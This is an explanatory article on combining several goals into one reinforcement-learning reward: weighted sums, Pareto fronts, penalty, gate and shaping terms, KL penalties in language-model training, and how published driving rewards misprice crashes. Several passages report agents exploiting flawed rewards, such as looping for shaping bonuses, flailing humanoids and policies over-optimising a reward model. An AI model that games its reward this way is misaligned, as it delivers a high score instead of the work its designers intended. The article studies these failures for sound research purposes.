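# Combining several goals into one reward in reinforcement learning: weights, penalty terms and how they fail

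## From several goals to one number

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Engineers apply it to robots, power systems, water supplies, games and trading, and most of these tasks have more than one goal. For example, a delivery should be quick and safe, and a medical treatment should work and have mild side effects. The reward is usually a single number, so someone has to combine the goals before training starts. The common way is to multiply each goal's score by a weight and add the results, counting unwanted events as negative.

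### States, actions and returns

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in a *state*, which describes everything about the situation that is relevant to what happens next (for a robot, perhaps its position, load and battery charge). The agent takes an *action*, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The agent then receives a *reward*, a number for that step. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

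The agent tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode. In tasks with no fixed end, later rewards usually count for less. A *discount factor* between 0 and 1 multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, so with a factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away adds about 0.35 to the return. In tasks that stop after a set time, the return is typically a plain sum. Most environments and some policies involve chance, so the same policy can earn different returns on different runs. A policy's *value* is its expected return, the average over those runs, and an optimal policy has the highest value.

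Even experts can overlook that the return is a sum. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), asked 30 expert practitioners to write a reward for a small grid world. The agent had to keep its hunger sated for as many of 200 steps as possible, and it could eat only when it was not thirsty. In 53% of cases, the policy that maximised the reward was not the one the expert wanted. The experts tended to rate each state and action on its own, but the algorithm adds up those ratings over the whole episode. For instance, if being hungry but not thirsty earns at least as much reward as having eaten, the best policy is to walk to the water and keep drinking.

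### A reward with several entries

A task with several goals has the same states, actions and policies as a task with one goal, but at each step the agent receives a *vector reward*, a list of numbers with one entry per goal. Adding up each entry over the steps of a run gives one return per goal, and averaging these returns over runs gives one value per goal.

Take a robot that carries drinks around an office building. Its designer wants many deliveries and few spills. Suppose that only three policies are available, with these average results per shift:

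| Policy | Deliveries | Spills |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 8 |
| Middle | 6 | 3 |
| Careful | 4 | 0 |

If there were only one goal, we could rank the three policies by their values. With two goals, we can't rank the fast policy against the careful one, because the fast policy does better on deliveries and the careful one does better on spills. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, describe this as a partial ordering, in which some pairs of policies have a clear winner but others can't be ranked without information about priorities.

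One policy *Pareto-dominates* another when it is at least as good on every goal and strictly better on at least one. A policy that no other policy dominates is *Pareto-optimal*. All three of the robot's policies are Pareto-optimal, because deliveries (10, 6, 4) and spills (8, 3, 0) both fall with each row of the table, so in any pair one policy delivers more and the other spills less. Their three pairs of scores make up the *Pareto front*. A fourth policy with 5 deliveries and 4 spills would not be on the front, since the middle policy delivers more and spills less. Anyone who wants more deliveries and fewer spills would prefer the middle policy to the fourth, however much they care about each goal. The choice among the original three depends on how much a spill matters relative to a delivery, which the front doesn't show.

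### The weighted sum and why it is convenient

*Scalarisation* is any rule that turns several goal scores into one number. The robot's designer might choose

```
reward = deliveries − w × spills
```

where w is a positive number, the price of one spill in deliveries. This is a *weighted sum*, or linear scalarisation. Once w has a value, each policy has a single score and the three fall into order, though which of them comes first depends on w. Formal definitions usually require positive weights that sum to 1. The robot's reward fits that form after division by 1 + w, with spills entered as a negative score, and the division leaves the order of the policies as it was. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, put the same point geometrically: only the direction of the list of weights matters, and its length does not.

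The great convenience of the weighted sum comes from a fact about averages. Write r₁ and r₂ for the rewards of two goals at step t, γ for the discount factor, E for the average over runs, and V₁ and V₂ for the two goals' values. Then

```
value of the summed reward = E( Σ γᵗ (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂) )
                           = w₁ E( Σ γᵗ r₁ ) + w₂ E( Σ γᵗ r₂ ) = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂
```

When the weights are fixed, the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages. The designer can therefore add the weighted goals together at each step and give the algorithm a single number as the reward. A policy maximises this reward exactly when it maximises the weighted sum of values, so any standard algorithm works unchanged.

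Suppose the fast policy has two equally likely kinds of shift, one with 11 deliveries and 6 spills, the other with 9 deliveries and 10 spills. With w at one half, the shifts score 8 and 4, which average 6. The average shift has 10 deliveries and 8 spills, and it also scores 6. If a penalty of 5 for any shift with more than 8 spills replaces the penalty per spill, the two shifts score 11 and 4, an average of 7.5, but the average shift avoids the penalty and scores 10. The designer then has to decide whether the average score or the score of the average shift matters. The new penalty also depends on a running count of spills, and unless the state includes that count, the state and action no longer determine the reward for a step. Roijers and colleagues explain that this is a problem because most standard algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state as the next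 reward plus the discounted value of the state after it, and so assumes that returns are additive. Including the history in the state makes them additive again, but leaves many more states to learn about.

Shi and Knox list ease of interpretation as another advantage of weighted sums, and note that a designer can often put the curvature into the goal scores and keep the combination linear. Sometimes the weighted sum is also exactly what the designer wants to maximize. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, a mining company extracts several minerals and sells them at the day's price per kilo, so the sum of the amounts weighted by price is the company's revenue.

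Researchers have long disagreed about whether a single reward can always represent several goals. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Under this hypothesis, a problem can have many goals, but they can always be converted into one reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out what must be true of a set of goals for the hypothesis to hold, without affirming or refuting it. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to Sutton and three co-authors, argues against relying on single-number rewards. Even if a suitable reward always exists, someone training a robot still has to find it.

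### The design loop, and who makes the judgement

In practice, people choose the sizes of the rewards and penalties by trial and error. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes this process, called *reward engineering*, for a water reservoir with a hydroelectric plant. The engineer sets a large penalty for a flood, a positive reward for the power produced at each time step, and a negative reward for each time step in which farmers get less irrigation water than they need. The agent trains on the total. The engineer then checks the resulting policy, changes the numbers and retrains until the behaviour is acceptable. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

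Language models now run much of this loop. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes the reward as code, trains policies on it, reads the results and revises the code. In one run on a button-pressing task for a robot arm, the model wrote eight candidate rewards. The best produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded. Most of the reward programs were still weighted sums, and the later rounds mainly tuned the coefficients. People also still needed to watch the trained policies. On two simulated humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and human raters found the movement unnatural in all nine. The only raters were two of the paper's authors, but the policies were flailing, so the ratings depended little on personal taste.

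Hayes and colleagues point out that an engineer who stops adjusting the reward once the results are acceptable may miss a far better policy, because the engineer has seen only the policies that a handful of rewards produced. They cite two studies of a wet clutch, a part whose piston should engage both quickly and smoothly. The earlier study used a single reward that captured both aims implicitly, and got acceptable results. The later one tried several ways of combining the aims and found better policies.

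Their more serious objection is that this workflow leaves an engineer to make a decision that belongs to a government. The size of the flood penalty determines how much electricity and irrigation water to give up for a lower risk of flooding. When adjusting it, the engineer has to guess both what the government wants and how the trained policy will respond. *Monetisation and Cost Function Scalarisation Cannot Guarantee Valid Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (2026) makes a related argument that, in optimisation generally, a single cost function is a model of somebody's preferences, usually one that nobody has checked, and that the people affected may not share the same preferences. They differ at the reservoir, where farmers downstream want the operator to store water through winter and spring for the irrigation season, while people on the shore want the lake kept low enough not to flood.

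One answer is that somebody must trade floods against power whatever the method, so the engineer's number only makes the trade explicit. Roijers and colleagues agree that choosing any policy applies some scalarisation, even if it is only implicit in the chooser's head. But they think the timing matters, because people find it harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose among actual alternatives. With a weighted sum, someone has to set the weights before seeing the policies they produce. An office manager may have no idea how many deliveries one spill is worth, and still be able to look at the robot's three policies and pick one.

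### Three complaints

Óscar Fernández Vicente's doctoral thesis, *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), lists three common technical complaints about engineered rewards: the weights are hard to specify "without prior empirical knowledge", the method handles nonlinear relationships between goals poorly, and the formulas become elaborate while explaining little. The thesis deals with market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell an asset and must balance profit against the risk of the stock they hold. The complaints appear in its background chapter as general observations, so they need evidence from elsewhere.

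*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows how much training it can take to find good weights. An agent had a main task and up to three rules of behaviour, such as staying out of lava, each with its own penalty weight. To find weights that kept the rules without ruining the task, the study tried seven values per weight, from a tenth of the main reward's scale to ten times it. Such a grid has 7 settings for one rule, 49 for two and 343 for three, and each setting requires training an agent. The alternative was to choose the weights by intuition.

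The complaint about nonlinearity combines several problems that have different remedies. Outcomes may not change in proportion to the weights. Hayes and colleagues warn that doubling the reward for power may not double the power output. Goals may also interfere with one another while the agent is learning. Finally, the designer's *utility function*, which describes how much the designer actually values each combination of scores, may not be a weighted sum. In that case, there may be no weights that select the best trade-off.

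Combining several goals into one reward can make an agent's choices hard to explain. Hayes and colleagues imagine a household robot that runs into a vase and breaks it, and its owner asks why it did not swerve. An agent trained on a single reward can report that swerving would have lowered the expected return by 3.451. The owner cannot tell from this figure which goal swerving would have harmed, or whether the mistake came from the agent's estimates or from the weights.

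## Penalties, bonuses, gates and shaping terms

We have to look at the individual terms of a reward to see why the total came out as it did. Only a few kinds of term are common in engineered rewards. The table shows how each might appear in the reward of the robot that carries drinks.

| Term | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step penalty | −c at every step | c = 0.1: a trip of 30 steps costs 3 |
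| Event penalty | −p when the event happens | p = 5: two spills cost 10 |
| Threshold penalty | −k × max(0, x − L) | k = 2, speed limit L = 1: a speed of 0.9 costs 0, a speed of 1.5 costs 1 |
| Quadratic penalty | −k × x² | k = 1: a tilt of 1 costs 1, a tilt of 3 costs 9 |
| Bonus | +b when the event happens | b = 10: three deliveries earn 30 |
| Product | u × v | delivery score u = 0.8, steadiness v = 0.5: the reward is 0.4 |
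| Gate | v if u ≥ L, otherwise 0 | L = 0.7, v = 0.5: u = 0.8 earns 0.5, u = 0.6 earns 0 |

A fixed penalty for an event is easy to write, but it is the same however severe the event is. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) covers self-driving rewards in which the simplest safety term is a fixed penalty for any collision, so a slow bump is penalized as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. One alternative is a penalty of x × (v² + 0.5), where v is the car's speed at impact and x sets the scale. The penalty is then 4.5x for a crash at speed 2 and 100.5x at speed 10, about 22 times as much.

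A threshold penalty can apply before anything has gone wrong. Some driving rewards use the time to collision, the number of seconds until the car would hit something if nothing changed course or speed. The penalty starts when this time falls below a critical value and may grow as the inverse of the time. With a critical value of 3 seconds, the penalty is 0 at 4 seconds, 0.5 at 2 seconds and 2 at half a second. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend such a term alongside the collision penalty, because a collision penalty alone gives a near miss the same score as a safe drive.

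A quadratic penalty is very small for small deviations and large for large ones. It also favors spreading deviations evenly over time. A tilt of 2 on each of two steps gives a total penalty of 8, while a tilt of 1 followed by a tilt of 3 gives 10, although the total tilt is the same. A market maker's penalty for the stock it holds can also be quadratic.

Products and gates make the reward for one goal depend on another. If both weights are one half, a weighted sum gives 0.5 to a robot that scores 1 on delivery and 0 on steadiness, and to a robot that scores 0.5 on both. The product gives the first robot 0 and the second 0.25. The scores must not be negative, because two negative scores multiply to a positive reward.

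A gate makes the dependence abrupt. In the grid-world tasks in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026), an agent that reaches the goal earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps / 324), and any other agent earns 0. Speed therefore counts only if the agent succeeds. Arriving after 20 steps earns 0.94, and arriving on the last step earns 0.1. But an agent that has never reached the goal gets no signal about whether it is getting closer. Designers also use gates to stop a minor goal from interfering with a major one during learning.

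### Costs, hints and limits

A line of code that subtracts 2x from the reward can have three purposes. It may penalize a real loss, such as the drink lost in a spill. It may be a *shaping term*, a hint that speeds up learning, such as a small penalty for facing away from the destination. Or it may stand in for a *constraint*, such as a limit of two spills per shift.

One test for a shaping term is whether the designer would still want it if the agent could learn perfectly without it. The designer doesn't care which way the robot faces as long as the drinks arrive, so they would drop the facing penalty and keep the spill penalty. To recognise a constraint, we can ask whether the designer would accept more of x in exchange for enough of something else. If a spill subtracts 2 from the reward and a delivery adds 1, a third spill is worthwhile when it brings three more deliveries, but under a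 limit of two spills, no number of deliveries makes up for the third. Some algorithms for constraints therefore keep adjusting the penalty weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, until the policy meets the limit.

Published rewards often mix terms for outcomes that matter with hints about how to achieve them. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and judged that 13 used shaping terms and that two more arguably did. They acknowledge that the classification is subjective when a paper doesn't discuss shaping. The hints included rewards for staying near the centre of the lane and for steering straight, and a penalty for changing lanes. The lane-change penalty could be harmful, for example when a car should move over because a pedestrian is behaving unpredictably.

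Knox and colleagues warn that such a term can appear to help because the agent learns faster, while the designer doesn't notice that the best policy under the new reward drives worse. They recommend defining the true reward and the shaping terms separately, reporting the return under each, and using only shaping that is guaranteed not to change the best policy.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

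Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on reward shaping include an example in which a bonus meant to speed up learning makes it more rewarding never to reach the goal. A bicycle starts at the first of four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the fourth. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the move into the goal, which gives 100. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for each forward move between positions. A forward move then earns 2 and a backward move still earns −1, so going forward and back earns 1. Without discounting, a bicycle that does this forever collects more reward than one that goes to the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem in 1998 with a more complicated simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it went round in circles near the start.

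Charging 3 for each move back solves the problem. Going forward and back then costs 2, exactly as it did before the designer added any hints. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general theorem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is typically higher for states closer to the goal. For each move from a state s to a state s′, the agent receives an extra reward

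```
F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)
```

where γ is the discount factor. The theorem is that adding F to the reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever potentials the designer picks.

The proof adds up the extra rewards over an episode. For three steps, writing Φ₀ to Φ₃ for the potentials of the states along the way,

```
(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀
```

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Over T steps, this telescoping sum leaves γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains when the first of these terms also disappears. In a task that can end, setting the potential of every final state to zero is enough. In an endless task, the potentials must be bounded, and the term then shrinks to zero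 because γ is below 1. The total is then −Φ(first state), which doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so shaping shifts the value of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

An ordinary penalty lacks this guarantee because its total depends on the route. If one route to the kitchen involves no spills and another involves two, a penalty of 5 per spill adds 0 to the first return and −10 to the second. The designer wants a penalty for a real harm to change which policy is best, but a term meant only as a hint could change it unintentionally. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, any other kind of change may make a worse policy optimal in some environment. A particular bonus may still be harmless in a given task, but showing that requires knowing more about the task.

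Writing a penalty in potential form removes its lasting effect. In one test, Khabibullaev and Dandekar lowered the potential of squares next to lava, so that the agent lost reward when it moved near the lava and regained roughly the same amount when it moved away. They found no detectable effect on learning.

Their main experiments show what the theorem does not cover. The agent had to cross a 9-by-9 grid through the single gap in a wall or in a line of lava, seeing only a small patch around itself. They first gave the agent a bonus whenever its straight-line distance to the goal shrank, with no penalty when it grew. None of 20 runs learned the task, and the trained agents went round in loops. By their calculation, stepping back and forth between two squares forever gave a total discounted reward of about 2, roughly as much as reaching the goal. When they used the same distance as a potential,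 most runs learned, but on the lava task, where the straight line often points into the lava, the agent did no better than without shaping. When the potential used the length of the shortest walkable path instead, the average success rate over training rose to 84%, compared with 56% without shaping.

Shaping also made training more dangerous. Over the first 500,000 steps on the lava task, with the larger field of view, the agent died in 23% of episodes without shaping and in 53% with the straight-line potential. The potentials were negative everywhere except at final states, including falling into lava, where they were zero, as the theorem requires. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava therefore gave a shaping reward of about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. The difference cancels out over a whole episode, so dying is never the best plan. But an agent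 early in training learns partly from rewards a few steps away, and it can die many times before it learns the value of a full episode.

### Too small, too large

A penalty has to be large enough to change the agent's choice. The robot's fast, middle and careful policies make 10, 6 and 4 deliveries per shift, with 8, 3 and 0 spills. If a spill costs 0.1 deliveries, the fast policy scores 9.2, well above the other two. If a spill costs 0.7, the fast policy scores 4.4, the middle one 3.9 and the careful one 4. The fast policy still scores highest, so the robot still spills 8 drinks per shift even though the penalty is seven times as large.

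If a penalty is too large, the agent may do nothing. Suppose the careful policy is no longer available and even a skilled robot spills something on one trip in ten. Each trip earns 1 for the delivery, minus w if the robot spills something, so its average reward is 1 − 0.1w. Once w exceeds 10, the robot does best by staying parked.

A much lower penalty can cause paralysis while the robot is still learning. A beginner that spills on half its trips earns 1 − 0.5w per trip. With w at 4, a skilled robot would gain 0.6 per trip, but the beginner loses 1. The beginner may learn to stay parked and so never make the trips that would teach it to carry drinks. A designer who looks only at the best policy under the reward would miss this problem.

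Driving has the same difficulty, since a car takes on risk as soon as it starts moving. Abouelazm and colleagues conclude that the reward must encourage movement. Some of the rewards they reviewed penalise a speed of zero, and others penalise every time step. Knox and colleagues pointed out that with such penalties, an agent may prefer crashing into a fixed obstacle that blocks the road to waiting, because the penalties for a long wait add up to more than the penalty for a crash.

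### When ending the episode pays

Suppose that a car pays 1 for every time step, that a crash costs 50 and ends the episode, and that arriving earns 20. An obstacle ahead will clear after 100 steps, and the destination is 10 steps beyond it. Without discounting, the two plans score

```
wait, then drive on:    −110 + 20 = −90
crash on the next step:   −1 − 50 = −51
```

so crashing is the better plan. The designer could raise the crash penalty above 89, but if the obstacle took 300 steps to clear, the penalty would have to exceed 289. Discounting puts a ceiling on the problem. With a factor of 0.99, a charge of 1 per step adds up to at most 100 even if the car waits forever, so a crash penalty above 100 is always enough.

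Positive step rewards cause the opposite problem. If the robot earns 1 for each step it stays upright and 10 for a delivery that ends the episode, then delivering at step 30 earns 40, while wandering around until the 200-step time limit earns 200.

Both cases arise because adding a constant c to every step's reward adds c times the length of the episode to the return, ignoring discounting. For example, a bonus of 1 for each step without a spill and a penalty of 1 for each step with a spill are equivalent in a shift of exactly 200 steps, because the bonus version gives every policy a return 200 higher. If the agent can end the shift early or prolong it, the bonus favours long shifts and the penalty favours short ones. The grid-world gate described earlier avoids rewarding an early death, because it subtracts the time penalty only from the reward for success.

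Positive step rewards may have contributed to some of the failed runs in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments. On the task with a wall and no lava, 3 of 10 runs with the shortest-path potential and the smaller field of view never learned. The discount factor in the shaping formula gives the agent a small positive reward on each step, even when it stands still. In the failed runs, the total undiscounted reward was 2.5 to 2.8 for episodes that ran out of time and about 2.1 for episodes that reached the goal. To test this explanation, the researchers added a constant to the potential, which turned the small reward into a small penalty. 2 of 10 runs still never learned, so the step reward can't be the whole explanation.

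### The price of drifting from a reference model

One of the most widely used penalty terms today appears in the training of language models. Here the policy is the model, and each action is a *token*, a word or part of a word. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model, the *reward model*, learns from people's preferences and scores each finished response. Its scores are only estimates of what people like, so a policy that pursues them without restraint can end up with responses that score well and read badly. The usual safeguard is a charge for moving away from a *reference model*, typically the language model as it was before this stage of training. As Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) write it in *A Comedy of Estimators*, the training maximises

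```
average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)
```

The KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. We compute it by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's probability. If the policy gives a response a probability of 0.2 and the reference model gives it 0.02, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.23. The logarithms for the individual tokens add up to the logarithm for the whole response, so an implementation can apply the penalty to each token separately.

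β sets the price of moving away. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the best policy under this objective as the reference model tilted towards responses with high reward. Each response's probability is proportional to

```
reference probability × exp(reward / β)
```

Suppose there are two possible responses, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. The best policy picks the better response 52% of the time when β is 10, 73% when β is 1, and over 99.9% when β is 0.1. If the reference model would never produce a response, the best policy never produces it either, whatever its reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so values of β from different projects are comparable only if the rewards have the same scale.

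This term works mostly as a penalty in place of a limit, because the designer wants the model to stay where the reward model's scores are reliable. It doesn't fit neatly into any of the three purposes, though. It resembles a hint in that staying close to an old model is rarely a goal in itself, but unlike potential-based shaping, it is supposed to change the best policy.

It also matters where the penalty is applied. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the traditional method subtracts it from the reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm that compares several responses to the same question, adds it to the *loss*, the quantity that each training update reduces. Shah and colleagues show that the two placements are not equivalent. Subtracting the plain logarithm from the reward gives the intended update on average, but adding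 it to the loss gives a penalty whose update averages to zero, because a model's probabilities always sum to 1. In their experiments, adding it to the loss made training unstable at some values of β. GRPO usually uses a different estimate of the divergence, which trained stably, but its updates don't match the intended penalty either.

In recent training reports, teams disagree about whether the term is worth having, but several keep it. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a system for reviewing scientific papers, uses it with a coefficient of 0.1 to prevent over-optimisation. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a model for catalyst materials, includes it to stop the language from getting worse, formats from drifting and the model from producing "exploitative outputs". *iGRPO* (2026), a method for training models to reason, applies the penalty to every token.

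Other papers drop the penalty. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) sets β to zero, citing earlier evidence that models perform better without it, and *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools while they reason, does the same. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a large open-weight model, reports that different subjects benefit from different penalty strengths, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none can work better. That makes sense if the penalty is mainly meant to guard against a faulty reward model, since a program can often check a mathematical answer directly. But this can't be the only consideration, because *iGRPO* keeps the penalty and reports its results on mathematics.

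The direct comparisons are small. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters with and without the penalty. Removing it raised average accuracy from 53.4% to 54.0% with GRPO but lowered it from 54.1% to 53.3% with the paper's own reward. Differences of this size give little reason to prefer either choice. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found a much larger effect in small models trained from scratch, where the only reward came at the end of the task. Without the penalty, GRPO collapsed, and its errors increased as training went on. However, that penalty was for moving away from the recent policy that had generated the training data. The result is evidence that the term can stabilise learning, but it doesn't show how much a model gains from staying close to a fixed reference.

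## What a weight means and why it is hard to know in advance

A weight is an exchange rate between goals. If the drinks robot earns 1 for a delivery and loses 5 for a spill, one spill cancels the reward from five deliveries. This does not mean that avoiding spills matters five times as much as delivering drinks, because each goal's effect on the total reward also depends on how many deliveries and spills there are. A robot that makes 100 deliveries and spills one drink earns 100 for the deliveries and loses 5 for the spill.

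Treating weights as exchange rates between outcomes can reveal trade-offs that are hard to defend. In *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), a simulated car receives 25 for arriving, loses 10 for hitting another vehicle and loses 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The penalty for hitting a pedestrian is therefore three fifths of the reward for arriving, and the same as the penalty for driving off the road. The paper is about safe reinforcement learning, so the car may have other safeguards, but the reward itself weighs these events this way.

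### What the rate depends on

The same penalty has a different weight in different units. If each spill loses 200 millilitres, a weight of 5 per spill is a weight of 0.025 per millilitre. Knox and colleagues describe a 2017 reward by Dosovitskiy and colleagues that adds 1 for each metre a car progresses and subtracts 0.00002 for each unit of collision damage. Knox and colleagues give the damage on a scale from 0 to 1, so the damage term for a total wreck cancels the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress.

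Multiplying every weight by the same number changes nothing. In *SUN* (2026), a language model chooses the weights for a robot's reward, and its instructions treat weights of 1 and 2 as equivalent to 2 and 4.

The rate also depends on how often each term applies. A penalty of 0.01 per step cancels a final reward of 10 over 1,000 steps, but only a tenth of it over 100 steps. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a base penalty of 5 for a collision and a penalty of 3.5 for unnecessary idling. If the idling penalty applied once per trip, it would be smaller than the base collision penalty. If it applied at every time step, two steps of idling would add up to a larger penalty, 7.

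Discounting changes how much early events count relative to late ones. With a discount factor of 0.99, an event 100 steps away counts 0.37 times as much as the same event now. In the 1,000-step example, the small penalties and the final reward therefore no longer balance. The penalties add up to about 1, but the reward of 10 shrinks to about 0.0004 because it comes at the end.

The time that 100 steps cover depends on the length of a step. In the driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined, a step lasted from 33 milliseconds to 2 seconds, and most of the papers used a discount factor of 0.99. With that factor, a reward 10 seconds ahead is multiplied by about 0.05 if steps last 33 milliseconds, 0.37 if they last 0.1 seconds, and 0.95 if they last 2 seconds. Halving the length of a step also doubles the total of any per-step penalty over a given time, unless the designer halves the penalty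 too.

Finally, an event that ends the episode can reduce the agent's total reward by more than its penalty, because the agent also loses everything it would have earned afterwards. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask et al., 2026), simulated cars earn 0.25 for each waypoint they reach. The penalty for hitting another vehicle is C × (1 + 0.1v), where v is the speed in metres per second and C is a number between 0 and 1 that varies from car to car. If C is 0.5 or more, the crash also ends the episode. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second might have 40 waypoints left. If C is 0.49, the car loses 0.98 for a crash and drives on. If C is 0.5, the penalty is 1, but the car also loses the 10 points it could have earned from the remaining waypoints. The total loss is then 11, so raising C by about 2% makes the loss from a crash about eleven times as large.

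*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) uses a similar rule. A collision replaces the car's whole reward for a 3.2-second stretch with −5 and removes the value of anything that would have come later. A reader can learn little from the −5 about how heavily a crash is penalized without an estimate of what the car would otherwise have earned. Abouelazm and colleagues similarly argue that hand-set collision penalties are hard to interpret because their effect depends heavily on the size of the other reward terms.

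### The weight as the slope of the front

The effect of a weight also depends on which policies are available. Leave the robot's middle policy aside for now, and compare the fast policy (10 deliveries, 8 spills) with the careful one (4 deliveries, no spills). If a spill costs w deliveries, the scores are

```
fast:     10 − 8w
careful:   4
```

and they are equal when w is 0.75. At any lower price the robot spills 8 drinks per shift, and at any higher price it spills none. That is why raising the price from 0.1 to 0.7 made no difference earlier. One more step, to 0.8, removes every spill and 60% of the deliveries.

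The switching point is 6/8, the number of deliveries the robot gives up for each spill it avoids. On a graph of deliveries against spills, it is the slope of the line between the two policies. It doesn't depend on how much the office minds spills.

With a continuous range of policies, the jump becomes a gradual change, and the weight still corresponds to a slope. Write V₁ and V₂ for the values of two goals, and suppose that the Pareto front is a smooth curve V₂ = f(V₁), where f gives the best V₂ available at each V₁. The best policy under a weighted sum is at the point where a small move along the curve no longer changes the total:

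```
maximise        w₁V₁ + w₂ f(V₁)
at the optimum  w₁ + w₂ f′(V₁) = 0
so              w₁ / w₂ = −f′(V₁)
```

The ratio of the weights, with a minus sign, equals the slope of the front at the chosen point. The slope is negative because, when higher is better on both goals, gaining on one means losing on the other. This assumes that the front bends outwards, so that each further gain on one goal means giving up more of the other. If the front has a corner, a range of weights leads to the same policy.

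Suppose that the designer can vary the robot's speed continuously, and that the best policy with S spills per shift makes 4 + 2S − 0.1S² deliveries, for up to 10 spills. The slope of this curve is 2 − 0.2S. Setting it equal to w gives S = 10 − 5w, and so

| Price of a spill, w | Spills | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 5 | 11.5 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 13.4 |
| 0 | 10 | 14 |

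Doubling the reward for a delivery while keeping the spill penalty the same amounts to halving w. Lowering w from 1 to 0.5 raises deliveries by only 16% but spills by 50%. Hayes and colleagues warn about this effect in their example of doubling the reward for power.

A designer willing to accept about 5 spills per shift needs a weight of 1. To work that out, they have to know the slope of the front at 5 spills, which depends on how many deliveries the best policies with slightly more or slightly fewer spills would make. In practice they learn this by training those policies.

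Weights can be set in advance when somebody already knows the exchange rate between the goals. The mining company that sells its minerals at market prices can use those prices as weights, train once and accept whatever mixture comes out. It doesn't need to know the front, because it cares about the mixture only for the revenue it brings. Setting weights is hard when people know roughly what result they want and have to work backwards to the weights that would produce it.

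A weight that gave the right result can also stop doing so when the robot or its surroundings change. Suppose the cups are fitted with lids, and the robot now spills half as many drinks for any given number of deliveries. With w still at 1, the best policy makes 13.4 deliveries and 3.75 spills. Spills have fallen by a quarter instead of a half, because the robot now gets more reward by going faster. If the office wanted the full reduction, the designer would have to find a new weight.

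### How many crashes a driving reward allows

Knox and colleagues used this kind of reasoning in 2021 to check published rewards for self-driving cars. They surveyed 19 papers published between 2017 and 2020 and studied ten of them closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending an episode, so the team had to write to most of the authors.

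The first check compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car. The comparison was possible for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those gave the crash the higher return.

This can happen even when the penalty looks severe, as in the reward used by Liang and colleagues (2018). The car lost 100 points for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian, but it earned a reward equal to its speed in kilometres per hour ten times a second. At 60 km/h, it therefore earned 100 points in a sixth of a second. For a trip of 1 km, Knox and colleagues estimated a return of 16,900 for the car that crashed halfway and 0 for the parked car, even after deducting the crash penalty and another 1,000 for a second in the wrong lane.

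The problem with this reward is that an agent that can't yet drive safely still scores better by driving than by staying where it is. This doesn't mean the trained cars crashed on purpose, since completing the trip earned 36,000.

The other two rewards ranked the parked car above the crash, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk of a crash each would allow. They call this an *indifference point*. Suppose that the car arrives with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. Driving and staying parked have the same expected return when

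```
parked = p × arrival + (1 − p) × crash

so   p = (parked − crash) / (arrival − crash)
```

The ratio p / (1 − p) is the number of successful trips per crash. Adding half a trip for the drive that ended in the crash, then multiplying by the trip length, gives the distance per crash at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked.

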